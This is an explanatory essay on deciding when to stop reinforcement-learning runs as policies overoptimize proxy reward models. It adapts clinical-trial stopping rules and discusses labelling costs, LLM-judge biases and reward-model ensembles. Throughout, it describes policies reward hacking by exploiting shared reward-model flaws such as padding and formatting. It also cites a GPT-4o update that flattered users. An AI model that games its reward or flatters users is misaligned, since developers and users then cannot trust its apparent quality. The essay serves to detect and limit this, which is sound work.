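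By April 1989 the evidence was much stronger. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, which was 2.5 times the risk (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The results for all three drugs combined had crossed the boundary for harm, and the board recommended ending the encainide and flecainide arms when only about 15% of the expected events had been recorded. Once all the data had arrived, the total was 63 deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests on the two drugs, against 26 on placebo.

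Moricizine continued in a redesigned trial, which also had a placebo group during the first two weeks of treatment. In those two weeks, 15 patients on the drug died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo. By then the main comparison had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit, so the board ended the trial in July 1991 for both harm and futility.

The early heartbeats predicted death in patients not treated for them, but suppressing them with encainide and flecainide did not prevent death. Answer length can mislead a reward model in the same way. However, training against a proxy reward usually helps at first, whereas the drugs showed no early benefit.

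### Matching the parts

| Trial | Training run | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate endpoint | Proxy reward | Every training step pushes directly on the proxy reward |
| Clinical endpoint | Gold reward | Deaths are easy to verify, whereas a gold reward may be biased |
| Patients | Evaluation prompts | Prompts cannot be harmed, and two policies can answer the same one |
| Control arm | Reference checkpoint | The developer chooses which checkpoint to compare against |
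| Treatment | Training received so far | The policy changes between looks |

A decline can go unnoticed if the reference checkpoint is poorly chosen. In the example run, the final checkpoint is still 0.61 standard deviations better than the starting policy, the obvious counterpart of a placebo group, so comparing the two would support training to the end. A comparison with checkpoint 5 would show no appreciable loss before checkpoint 17. The reference has to be close to the best policy so far, although choosing it by its measured score introduces bias.

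The largest statistical difference from a trial is that the treatment keeps changing during training. Encainide was the same drug in 1989 as in 1987, so each new patient added evidence about the same effect. Labels from checkpoint 8 are evidence about checkpoint 12 only if the developer assumes that quality changes smoothly. Pooling all the labels collected so far would be a mistake. In the example run, the average gold reward over all checkpoints to date keeps rising until checkpoint 15, five checkpoints after gold reward itself peaks.

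Other differences make a wrong decision less harmful in training. Evaluation puts no patients at risk, so the ethical reason for stopping quickly on weak evidence mostly disappears. Most stops are also reversible. DeMets and colleagues note that trials rarely offer a second chance, because an early stop can permanently damage a promising treatment's reputation. By contrast, a developer who has saved the policy's weights and the optimizer's state can pause, buy more labels and resume. A false alarm then mainly causes a delay, unless the developer has given up the processors in the meantime.

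### Continue by default, or stop by default

Evidence of benefit ends a trial, but it is a reason to continue training. Training can therefore continue unless an interim check shows a decline, or stop unless a check shows an improvement, as with the gates for self-modifying agents.

The default determines which error the developer can cap directly. If the run continues by default, the boundary limits the probability of a false alarm, and the risk of a late stop depends on the number of labels per look. If the run stops by default, the boundary limits the probability of continuing without an improvement, and the risk of a false alarm depends on the number of labels per look.

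Suppose the developer of the example run looks at every fifth checkpoint and compares it with the one from the previous look. The estimated change has a standard error of 0.05, which requires about 800 independent gradings of each checkpoint if individual scores have a standard deviation of one. Either rule requires a change of 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.10, in the relevant direction. This threshold gives a 2.5% error rate for a single look and is not corrected for repeated looks.

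| Look at checkpoint | True change since the previous look | Chance of stopping if the default is to continue | Chance of stopping if the default is to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.85 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | +0.15 | under 0.1% | 14% |
| 15 | −0.11 | 59% | over 99.9% |

Stopping by default works better here. It almost always ends the run by checkpoint 15, and its 14% chance of a false alarm comes at the peak, where stopping does no harm. Continuing by default misses the decline 41% of the time and then runs to the planned end.

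The ranking changes when the developer looks more often. Suppose the developer compares every checkpoint with the one before, using fresh labels for both. The true gain from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5 is 0.08, less than the 0.10 the rule requires. Stopping by default would end the run by checkpoint 5 about 85% of the time. Continuing by default would avoid this but would usually miss a decline, because even the largest drop between neighbouring checkpoints, 0.07 at the end of the run, would trigger a stop only 27% of the time. Continuing by default needs a comparison with an older checkpoint, so that a slow decline has time to add up.

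A rule that stops by default does worst when improvement is slow but steady. If quality rose by 0.05 between looks, the rule would stop at 83% of them. But continuing by default would usually let a run carry on even if its quality never changed, as with the legal-reasoning run whose true reward stayed near zero. A reasonable compromise is to continue by default at frequent looks and require an improvement at a few widely spaced ones, which would serve as a futility rule.

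### Setting error rates from costs

The usual 2.5% comes from medicine and has no special standing in training. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that quality has declined. Let F be the cost of stopping a run that has not declined, and L the cost of letting a declining run continue to the next look. Continuing has an expected cost of pL and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so the developer should stop when

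p > F / (F + L)

If a late stop and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a late stop is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%.

The probability p differs from the boundary's error rate. Suppose that, before the look at checkpoint 15, the developer puts the chance of a decline at 20%. The look detects a decline 59% of the time and gives a false alarm 2.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a decline is about 86% if the look signals one and about 9% if it does not. A threshold of 20% lies between these two values, so the developer should follow the rule.

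The same look may not be enough when the two errors differ more in severity. If a late stop is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 5%, and even a look with no signal leaves too much risk. The developer should collect more labels or stop, which in practice means stopping by default. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a late stop, the threshold is 91%, and the signal does not justify stopping without further evidence.

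### Fixing the rule in advance

A developer who has spent months on a run has reasons to explain away a bad interim result. Trial sponsors guard against this through prespecification, writing down the rule before anyone sees results. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. It recommends that, before a trial begins, the sponsor specify and justify the number and timing of interim analyses, the statistical methods and the rule for each decision. For a training run, the equivalent document would also name the gold reward, the evaluation prompts and the reference checkpoint.

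Prespecified rules can leave room for judgment. For futility, ICH generally recommends nonbinding rules, which let a trial continue after crossing the boundary without raising the risk of a false claim of benefit. A training rule can allow similar exceptions, depending on the default. If the run continues by default, overruling a stop cannot cause a false alarm, but stopping early because a chart looks bad can. If the run stops by default, each exception that lets it continue weakens the limit on late stops.

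ICH released a draft of E20 for consultation in June 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that industry groups praised the draft overall but objected that adaptive designs seemed to need more justification than conventional ones. Eglovitch's account of ICH's June 2026 assembly, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026), does not list E20 among the guidelines adopted. The assembly was due to meet again in November 2026, so E20's status may have changed since then.

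### Training to the end and choosing afterwards

A developer could avoid stopping rules by training to the planned end, saving every checkpoint and then keeping the best. This removes the risk of a false alarm and lets the developer see the whole curve before deciding. It may also need fewer labels. In the example run, the developer could grade checkpoints 5, 10, 15 and 20, then use the rest of the labelling budget on checkpoints near the best of those four.

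Selection errors are a weaker objection to this proposal than they might seem. With 800 gradings per checkpoint, a policy that is truly 0.10 worse than checkpoint 10 would outscore it only about 2% of the time. Choosing checkpoint 8 or 12 by mistake would lose just 0.02. The selected checkpoint's measured score will tend to be too high, but fresh labels can correct that.

Computation matters more. Training the example run to the end spends half of its budget after the peak, and stopping at checkpoint 15 would save a quarter. Suppose a full run costs $100,000, and six in ten such runs follow the example curve while the rest keep improving. If each run is checked at every fifth checkpoint and continues by default, the average saving is 0.6 × 0.59 × $25,000, or about $8,900. At $2 per grading, scoring the starting policy and checkpoints 5, 10 and 15 costs $6,400. Monitoring therefore saves more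 than it costs, even before counting the labels needed to choose a checkpoint after training. For a $10,000 run, the saving would be about $890 and the labels would still cost $6,400, so training to the end would be better.

Stopping early also leaves part of the budget for fixing the reward. The developer could return to checkpoint 10, improve the proxy and continue from there. The decline came later under Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics, which suggests this may be worthwhile. A developer who trains to the end has already spent the budget by the time they learn of the problem.

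The case for stopping during the run is strongest when the policy can act outside the training system. Some runs train agents that execute code, send messages or make purchases. If those tools connect to live services, a deteriorating policy can delete someone's files or send false messages during training, and restoring an earlier checkpoint will not undo this. The people affected are in much the same position as patients in a trial, and the medical reason for acting on weaker evidence of harm applies again. For a short, cheap run that produces only text in an isolated system, choosing a checkpoint afterwards is usually enough.

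## Measuring true quality on held-out data during a run

Every stopping rule described so far compares estimates of the gold reward at two checkpoints. These estimates can be wrong because there are too few labels or because the labels do not reflect true quality. Collecting more labels helps only with the first problem.

### How many labels a look needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a decline of δ between two checkpoints. The number of labels needed at each checkpoint is

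n = 2σ²(1 − c)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single grade, including any disagreement between raters. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives a one-sided false-alarm rate of 2.5% for one look, and z₂ = 1.28 gives 90% power. The last term, c, is the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt, and is zero if they answer different prompts. With σ = 1 and c = 0, the formula reduces to n = 21/δ². In the example run, a comparison with the peak at checkpoint 10 gives these requirements:

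| Later checkpoint | Distance relative to the peak | True decline δ | Labels per checkpoint, different prompts | Labels per checkpoint, same prompts (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.041 | 12,500 | 6,200 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.108 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.386 | 140 | 70 |

At $2 per label, detecting the decline at checkpoint 13 with different prompts would cost $50,000, while stopping a $100,000 run there saves only $35,000. Checkpoint 15 is a more realistic target. These figures also assume that the developer knows where the peak is and looks only once. Correcting for repeated looks raises the labeling cost.

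Using the same prompts saves labels because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that variation. On an English–German translation dataset, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) estimated that giving the two systems different texts would increase the variance of a human comparison by 128%, which corresponds to a c of about 0.56. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommend pairing.

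A rater can instead read both responses and pick the better one. If scores are normally distributed and c is 0.5, the response from checkpoint 15 beats the one from checkpoint 10 about 45.7% of the time, and detecting the difference takes about 1,400 comparisons. If raters pick the worse response a quarter of the time, the win rate becomes 47.8% and detecting the difference takes about 5,700 comparisons.

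The formula treats prompts as independent, but three paraphrases of one question carry less information than three different questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions when it calculates uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If standard errors were that far off, a look designed for a 2.5% false-alarm rate would have a rate of 12% to 22%.

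### What can supply the labels

Experts are the slowest and most expensive source. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts grade answers from six language models. The answers averaged 7,500 words, and an expert took about 50 minutes to grade each one. At that pace, grading 900 prompts at two checkpoints would take 1,500 hours. Pairs of experts agreed on how to order two answers only about two-thirds of the time, although each expert's own rankings and rubric scores were fairly consistent. About 100 questions were enough to separate neighbouring models in the ranking, but two checkpoints from one run usually differ much less than two commercial models.

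Crowdworkers cost less, but they check responses less thoroughly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers on about 63% of comparisons. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links.

Ordinary users can be misled too. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o validate almost anything users told it. The update did well on benchmarks and users preferred it in A/B tests, but expert testers said it felt off. OpenAI released it and withdrew it three days later.

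Scoring answers with a large reward model is far cheaper than paying human raters. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generated 12.5 million answers with a small policy and scored them with both a proxy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. This took about 700 GPU hours, or a fifth of a second of GPU time per answer. A reward model also gives the same answer the same score every time, so there is no rater noise. But it is usually trained on the same kind of human comparisons as the proxy, so it may have the same flaws.

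Many developers use a prompted language model as the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 400 pairs of chat responses with human preference labels. The best setup matched the human labels 71% of the time and cost about $0.001 per comparison. A setup costing $0.015 per comparison did slightly worse.

Soumik also gave the judges pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and lists. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Length bias varied more between models. When one answer was padded, Llama 3.3 tended to choose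 the longer version (a score of 0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 tended slightly to choose the shorter one (−0.12).

If the policy's answers become longer or more heavily formatted during training, such biases may keep the judge's scores rising while the content gets worse.

The judge's prompt can also shift scores. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of accepted and rejected examples shown to the judge. When most examples were accepted ones, measured accuracy on a video question-answering benchmark rose by 26.8 points. When the same proportion were rejected ones, the judge stayed close to human consensus. A developer should therefore balance the examples and keep the judge's version and prompt unchanged throughout a run.

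Benchmarks with known answers need no raters, but their scores are noisier than they look. With 2,000 questions and accuracy near 70%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 1.4 points, before any reduction from pairing their results by question. *evalci* (2026) also warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

Benchmarks also miss whatever they do not test, as the GPT-4o update showed, but they are still useful alongside a judge. Lambert notes that preference training can improve chat scores while making a model worse at mathematics and coding. Lambert also notes that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a checkpoint that scored better on those skills instead of the ones that scored highest with chat judges.

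The table estimates what one look at 900 prompts and two checkpoints would involve.

| Instrument | Cost | Delay | Noise | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,500 hours for very long answers | A week or more | High | Standards differ between experts |
| Crowdworkers | $3,600 at $2 per grade | Days | High | Plausible but unchecked claims |
| Larger reward model | About 6 GPU minutes with a small policy | Minutes | Only from the choice of prompts and responses | Flaws in common with the proxy |
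| LLM judge | $1 to $14 | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Formatting, length, examples in its prompt |
| Task benchmark | Computation only | Minutes to hours | Depends on the number of questions | Omits untested qualities |

### One preference model to train on and one to watch

Bai and colleagues tried a check that needs no new labels. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model, their term for a reward model, on each half. They then trained policies against one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the results.

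The train and test models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the train model scored the policy higher than the test model did. This divergence eventually appeared at every policy size, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

The divergence is a sign that the policy has begun to exploit flaws specific to the train model. It does not show when true quality peaks, because the test score can still be rising when the gap opens. The size of the gap is also not a reliable measure of harm, as Gao and colleagues' penalized runs showed. Developers should therefore apply the stopping boundary to a fall in the test score and treat the gap as a reason to buy human labels.

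Splitting the data exposes only errors that differ between the halves. A pattern that arose by chance in one half will probably be absent from the other. But if annotators favoured long answers throughout the dataset, both models will reward padding, and the test score will keep rising as true quality falls. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two models might fail in the same way. Splitting also leaves each model with half as many comparisons to learn from, and a proxy trained on less data tends to be easier to exploit.

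### Errors that reward models share

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their mistakes differ. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Their gold model labelled the training comparisons, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

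With best-of-n sampling, using the lowest score among several reward models or penalizing their disagreement prevented any visible decline in gold reward up to n = 12,500. Averaging their scores did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy. In RL, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered final quality.

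Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected as best. Reward models that shared the selector's pretrained model overrated those responses, while reward models built on a different one scored them significantly lower. The disagreement increased during RL.

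Eisenstein and colleagues argue that Bai and colleagues' check may understate reward hacking because its two preference models had the same pretraining data. The model used to monitor training should at least come from a different pretraining run than the reward model, but even that is not enough, because some flaws appeared in every ensemble. Summaries became too wordy when policies were trained for quality and too short when they were trained for factual accuracy, and assistants overused formulaic answers.

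Different gold standards probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model defined true quality, so any bias it passed on to the proxies counted as correct. Human data can contain biases that every reward model learns but that a person reading the responses would still recognize as faults.

Panels of LLM judges have the same limitation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), which is 2.18 for this panel (k = 9, φ = 0.391). The panel did no better than its best member, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors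 would have produced fewer than one such item.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all of them. Suppose each score is true quality plus an error. If true quality were lower by some amount on certain responses and every judge's error were higher by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement between judges would be unchanged. A developer therefore needs other evidence, such as human labels or an exact check, to detect a shared error.

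A second model is a risky substitute for outside evidence of true quality. Afrin and Shihab found that the rankings of two held-out judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a gold reward is most needed.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a small human sample

The outside evidence need not cover every prompt. In prediction-powered inference, a judge scores a large set of responses and people grade a random part of it. The human grades provide an estimate of the judge's bias, which the developer subtracts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator for a single model. Applied to the change between two checkpoints, it becomes

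corrected change = judge's change on all prompts − (judge's change − raters' change on the sample)

Suppose the judge scores 5,000 prompts at checkpoints 10 and 15, and the average score rises by 0.05. On the prompts that people also graded, the judge's average rises by 0.06 while the raters' average falls by 0.10. The judge overstates the change by 0.16, so the corrected estimate is 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11.

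Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge adds. If people grade m of N prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs, the result is as precise as a human-only evaluation with

m_eff = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Detecting the decline at checkpoint 15 in the example run requires the precision of 900 human-graded prompts. With N = 5,000, people would have to grade about 750 prompts at a ρ² of 0.2, 580 at 0.4 and 400 at 0.6. At a ρ² of 0.6, human grading for both checkpoints costs $1,600 and the judge adds at most about $150, compared with $3,600 for human labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

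Judges may fall anywhere in this range. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a judge with four legal experts on 50 court cases and found correlations of 0.45 for factual consistency and 0.77 for the verdict, which give ρ² values of about 0.2 and 0.6. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the policy is as capable as the judge, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

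For a paired comparison, ρ should measure how well the change in the judge's scores between checkpoints matches the change in the raters' scores. A judge might, like human raters, score answers to easy prompts higher than answers to hard ones and still be unable to tell which checkpoint answered better. Afrin and Shihab describe Landesberg's audit of 5,000 chat prompts, in which overall agreement made a judge seem much better than it was at choosing between responses to the same prompt.

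The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical ratings, uncorrected scores were most likely to produce a false positive when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error produces narrow error bars, which can make even a small systematic bias look significant.

Arawjo advises choosing at least 30 prompts at random for human grading and having people grade the same prompts under both conditions. Anyone adjusting the judge's prompt should use other data, or the correction will underestimate the judge's errors. In a training run, the developer also needs a new sample of human grades each time they consider stopping. A correction estimated at checkpoint 5 may be wrong at checkpoint 15, because the policy has had time to learn what the judge overrates.

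### Choosing the comparison, the prompts and the timing

Using the checkpoint with the highest measured score as the reference can introduce a sizeable bias. If three checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.033, the highest score will overstate true quality by about 0.028 on average, a quarter of the decline at checkpoint 15. The developer can avoid this bias by using old labels to choose the reference, then grading it again alongside the new checkpoint on fresh prompts.

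Those prompts should be a random sample of the intended use, kept separate from the data for both the policy and the reward model. In Bai and colleagues' later runs, crowdworkers rated the checkpoints well below what the preference model had predicted from held-out prompts. Much of the discrepancy arose because the crowdworkers talked with the policies being compared, while in the held-out conversations other models had written all the earlier turns and the policy added only one reply. The evaluation of a chat assistant should therefore include whole conversations with the current policy.

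Reusing the same prompts for every measurement reduces noise but gradually makes them less reliable as held-out data, so a large pool is better. Even a well-chosen sample of 900 will include about one case, if any, of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses, so rare failures need separate checks.

If the label budget is fixed, looking more often leaves fewer prompts for each look, so it may not end the run any sooner on average. Suppose the developer of the example run can grade 3,600 prompts, each at both the current checkpoint and the reference. Four looks, one every five checkpoints, allow 900 prompts each. Ten looks, one every two checkpoints, allow 360 each. If the reference is the peak and c is 0.5, the run ends at about checkpoint 15.5 on average under both schedules, ignoring false alarms. More frequent looks sometimes catch the decline earlier, but each look is less likely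 to detect it, and there are more chances for a false alarm.

A better way to save labels is to use fewer early in the run. The gain of 0.85 by checkpoint 5 is large enough that it would be detectable with about 30 labels per checkpoint. The developer can score every checkpoint with a cheap judge and keep most of the human labels for when the judge's scores level off.

Raters should not know which checkpoint produced a response, since they may expect later ones to be better. Arnal and colleagues removed the models' names and shuffled the answers for each question. Even with names hidden, raters may learn to recognize a late checkpoint from its padding or stock phrases. Each grading session should also mix old and new checkpoints, because the raters may change over time. Bai and colleagues' pool of crowdworkers changed during their project, and the workers' quality probably improved. If stricter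 raters grade only the later checkpoints, response quality will appear to decline when it has not.

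## False alarms from repeated checks, and the boundaries that limit them

A test with a 5% false-positive rate keeps that rate only if the developer runs it once. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes a survey of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them the investigators analysed results while the trial was running, usually every four to six months, and most had no rule for when to stop.

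The table gives the chance of at least one false positive when nothing has changed and each look uses a 5% test.

| Looks | Data accumulate | Fresh data at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe described this inflation in 1969, and SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, gives both sets of figures. When data accumulate, the fifth look includes all the data from the fourth, so the two results usually agree. When each look uses fresh data, there is no overlap, and the chance of at least one false positive over k looks is 1 − 0.95^k. With fresh labels, a stopping rule that responds only to declines, at the 2.5% level, gives a false alarm in 12% of flat runs over five looks and 40% over 20.

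Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which two treatments worked equally well. After 143 patients in each group, 45 had recovered in one and 29 in the other, a difference significant at the 5% level. By the end, the groups were about two and a half times as large, the gap was still 16 patients, and the difference was no longer significant.

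### Three boundaries for five looks

Three stopping boundaries are commonly used to limit this error. The table shows how many standard errors each requires when the total one-sided false-alarm rate is 2.5%, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.09 |
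| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, which makes early stopping fairly easy. Pocock calculated that five looks raise the maximum size of a typical trial by 21% but reduce the average size by 31% if the treatment has the expected effect. Twenty looks reduce the average size by only 33%, so there is little reason to look more than five times.

Pocock's procedure has a drawback at the last look, where it requires stronger evidence than a single test would. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock uses as an illustration, tumours shrank in 53% of patients on one drug combination and 34% on the other. The difference was 2.06 standard errors, enough for a single test but not for the fifth of five looks. Many doctors would find it hard to accept that the result was inconclusive only because someone had looked earlier. According to SISCER, Pocock now recommends against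 the procedure.

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary at look i is 4.56/√i. This is equivalent to stopping when a running total of the evidence reaches a fixed level. Early on, only an extreme result can push the total that far. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, add that early patients may be unlike later ones and that the first results rest on few events. The last threshold is close to 1.96, so the trial needs few extra patients, typically 1% to 5% according to *Sequential testing*, Spotify's description of its platform for online experiments.

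Haybittle and Peto proposed a simpler rule, with one very high threshold for all the interim looks and nearly the usual one at the end. The version in the table allows a 0.1% chance of error at each of the first four looks and 2.1% at the fifth. By the Bonferroni inequality, the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the rule keeps the total within 2.5% whatever the timing of the looks and however their results are related. Its weakness is that the threshold drops sharply at the last look. A result of 2.9 standard errors at the fourth look would not stop the trial, but a weaker result of 2.1 at the fifth would count as a success.

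### Spending an error budget

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks at the data, but trials rarely follow such a schedule. DeMets and Lan describe the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, whose monitoring board planned seven meetings and used the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the sixth meeting, the drug's benefit reached 2.82 standard errors against a threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. The boundary assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings, but the board had met on calendar dates. Critics also asked what the boundary would have been if the board had called an extra meeting.

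Lan and DeMets's answer was to fix the rate at which the trial uses up its permitted error, instead of the looks themselves. Let t be the fraction of the planned data collected so far. A spending function α(t) gives the total false-positive probability that the trial may have used by then. It starts at zero and reaches the full 2.5% at t = 1. The most popular one closely imitates O'Brien–Fleming:

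α(t) = 2[1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. SISCER works through a trial that will end after 200 deaths. The first look comes after 58 deaths, so t = 0.29 and the function allows an error of 0.003%, which gives a threshold of 4.00 standard errors. The second comes after 110 deaths, at t = 0.55, when the permitted total is 0.25%. Software uses numerical integration to find the second threshold, 2.81, that makes the total chance of crossing at either look 0.25%. At the end, the same calculation with a total of 2.5% gives 1.97.

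The board can also add a look it hadn't planned, for example after 150 deaths. At t = 0.75, the function allows a total false-alarm probability of 0.97%, which gives a threshold of about 2.37. The extra look raises the final threshold only slightly, from 1.97 to about 2.01.

However, the timing of looks must not depend on the results. A board that schedules extra meetings because the evidence is nearing the boundary gives itself more chances to cross it. DeMets and Lan report that this has little effect on the error rate with the common spending functions, even if the board more than doubles how often it looks. Deliberate abuse of an unusual function, though, can double the error rate. The method also requires a planned total, which for a training run would be the label budget. According to *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), strict control of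 look times is typically infeasible in online experiments, and tests that stay valid at every check do not require it.

### Whether comparisons can accumulate during training

These boundaries assume that each new batch of data adds independent evidence about the same difference. A training run meets that assumption when quality has levelled off, every checkpoint is exactly as good as the reference, and the developer grades both on fresh prompts at each check. Every batch then has an expected difference of zero, so the running total behaves like trial data and the stated error rate holds.

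It fails if the developer saves money by grading the reference once and reusing those grades. An unlucky set of grades for the reference then affects every comparison. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, deal with the same problem in online experiments at Meta, where the same users supply data day after day. They replace the number of batches, t, with an effective number:

t² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs of batches, each batch with itself included)

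If the developer reuses the reference grades and the data are otherwise independent, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. Five batches are then equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.7 times what the developer calculates. At the fifth look alone, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 2.04 would give a false alarm 12% of the time.

Perini and colleagues tested the corrected boundaries on about 2,000 experiments. Some of these compared two identical versions of a product, so any apparent improvement was a false positive. The measured false-positive rates were consistent with the 10% target. The researchers' own boundary reduced the average length of an experiment from 14 days to 8.

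The policy also changes throughout training, which causes a more serious problem than correlated grades. If early checkpoints beat the reference, their wins stay in the running total and hide a later decline. Suppose the developer of the example run looks at every fourth checkpoint and uses checkpoint 4 as the reference from then on.

| Look at checkpoint | True difference from checkpoint 4 | Average difference over all looks so far |
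|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| 12 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| 16 | +0.08 | +0.17 |
| 20 | −0.16 | +0.09 |

By the end, the policy is worse than checkpoint 4, but the accumulated evidence still suggests that the policy is better. With 800 fresh gradings of each checkpoint at every look, the average would be about 3.5 standard errors above zero. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the rule has almost no chance of detecting the decline.

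Choosing a better reference removes the early wins, but accumulating comparisons still does not help on this curve. Against checkpoint 12, the comparisons at checkpoints 16 and 20 together give an expected decline of 7.1 standard errors. Checkpoint 20 alone gives 7.4, because the comparison at checkpoint 16 understates how far quality has fallen by checkpoint 20. Accumulating would help if quality dropped once and then stayed level. Change-detection methods are designed to keep that advantage by discarding early wins.

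The simplest sound procedure is to test only the labels from the latest look and split the allowed error rate evenly among the looks. With five looks, each gets 0.5%, and the threshold is 2.58 standard errors. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes standard corrections like this one as too conservative for accumulating data, but this one is almost exact when each look uses separate labels, because the precise threshold would be 2.57. The developer can also change the reference between looks, as long as the choice depends only on the old labels.

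The correction requires more labels. Detecting the decline at checkpoint 15 with 90% power takes 900 prompts if the developer looks only once, but about 1,280 with a threshold of 2.58.

### Which shape suits a training run

In medicine, the choice of boundary can determine whether a trial stops. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke. Its spending function allowed early stopping, and the trial ended at the first look, after 174 of 690 planned patients, with a benefit of less than three standard errors. It would have continued under an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary, which would have required about 4.3 standard errors at that point.

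Trial statisticians debated the best shape for stopping boundaries through the 1980s and 1990s before most came to favour ones that are strict early, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Their main reason was that a trial has few data at its first look. That reason does not apply to a training run that tests each look separately, because a developer can buy as many labels for checkpoint 4 as for checkpoint 20.

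A boundary that is strict early, such as O'Brien–Fleming, may suit a training run because overoptimization usually appears late, so an early signal of decline is more likely to be false. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) calculates which prior belief would make each boundary the natural choice. Pocock's corresponds to having no prior opinion. O'Brien–Fleming corresponds to believing that the treatment is slightly worse than the alternative, with as much confidence as if two complete trials had already shown it. The researchers found it hard to imagine anyone running a trial with that belief. The equivalent for a training run would be near-certainty that quality has not declined. A developer might reasonably be that confident about the first checkpoints under a well-tested reward, but not under a new one,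 because a badly flawed reward can make answers worse from the start.

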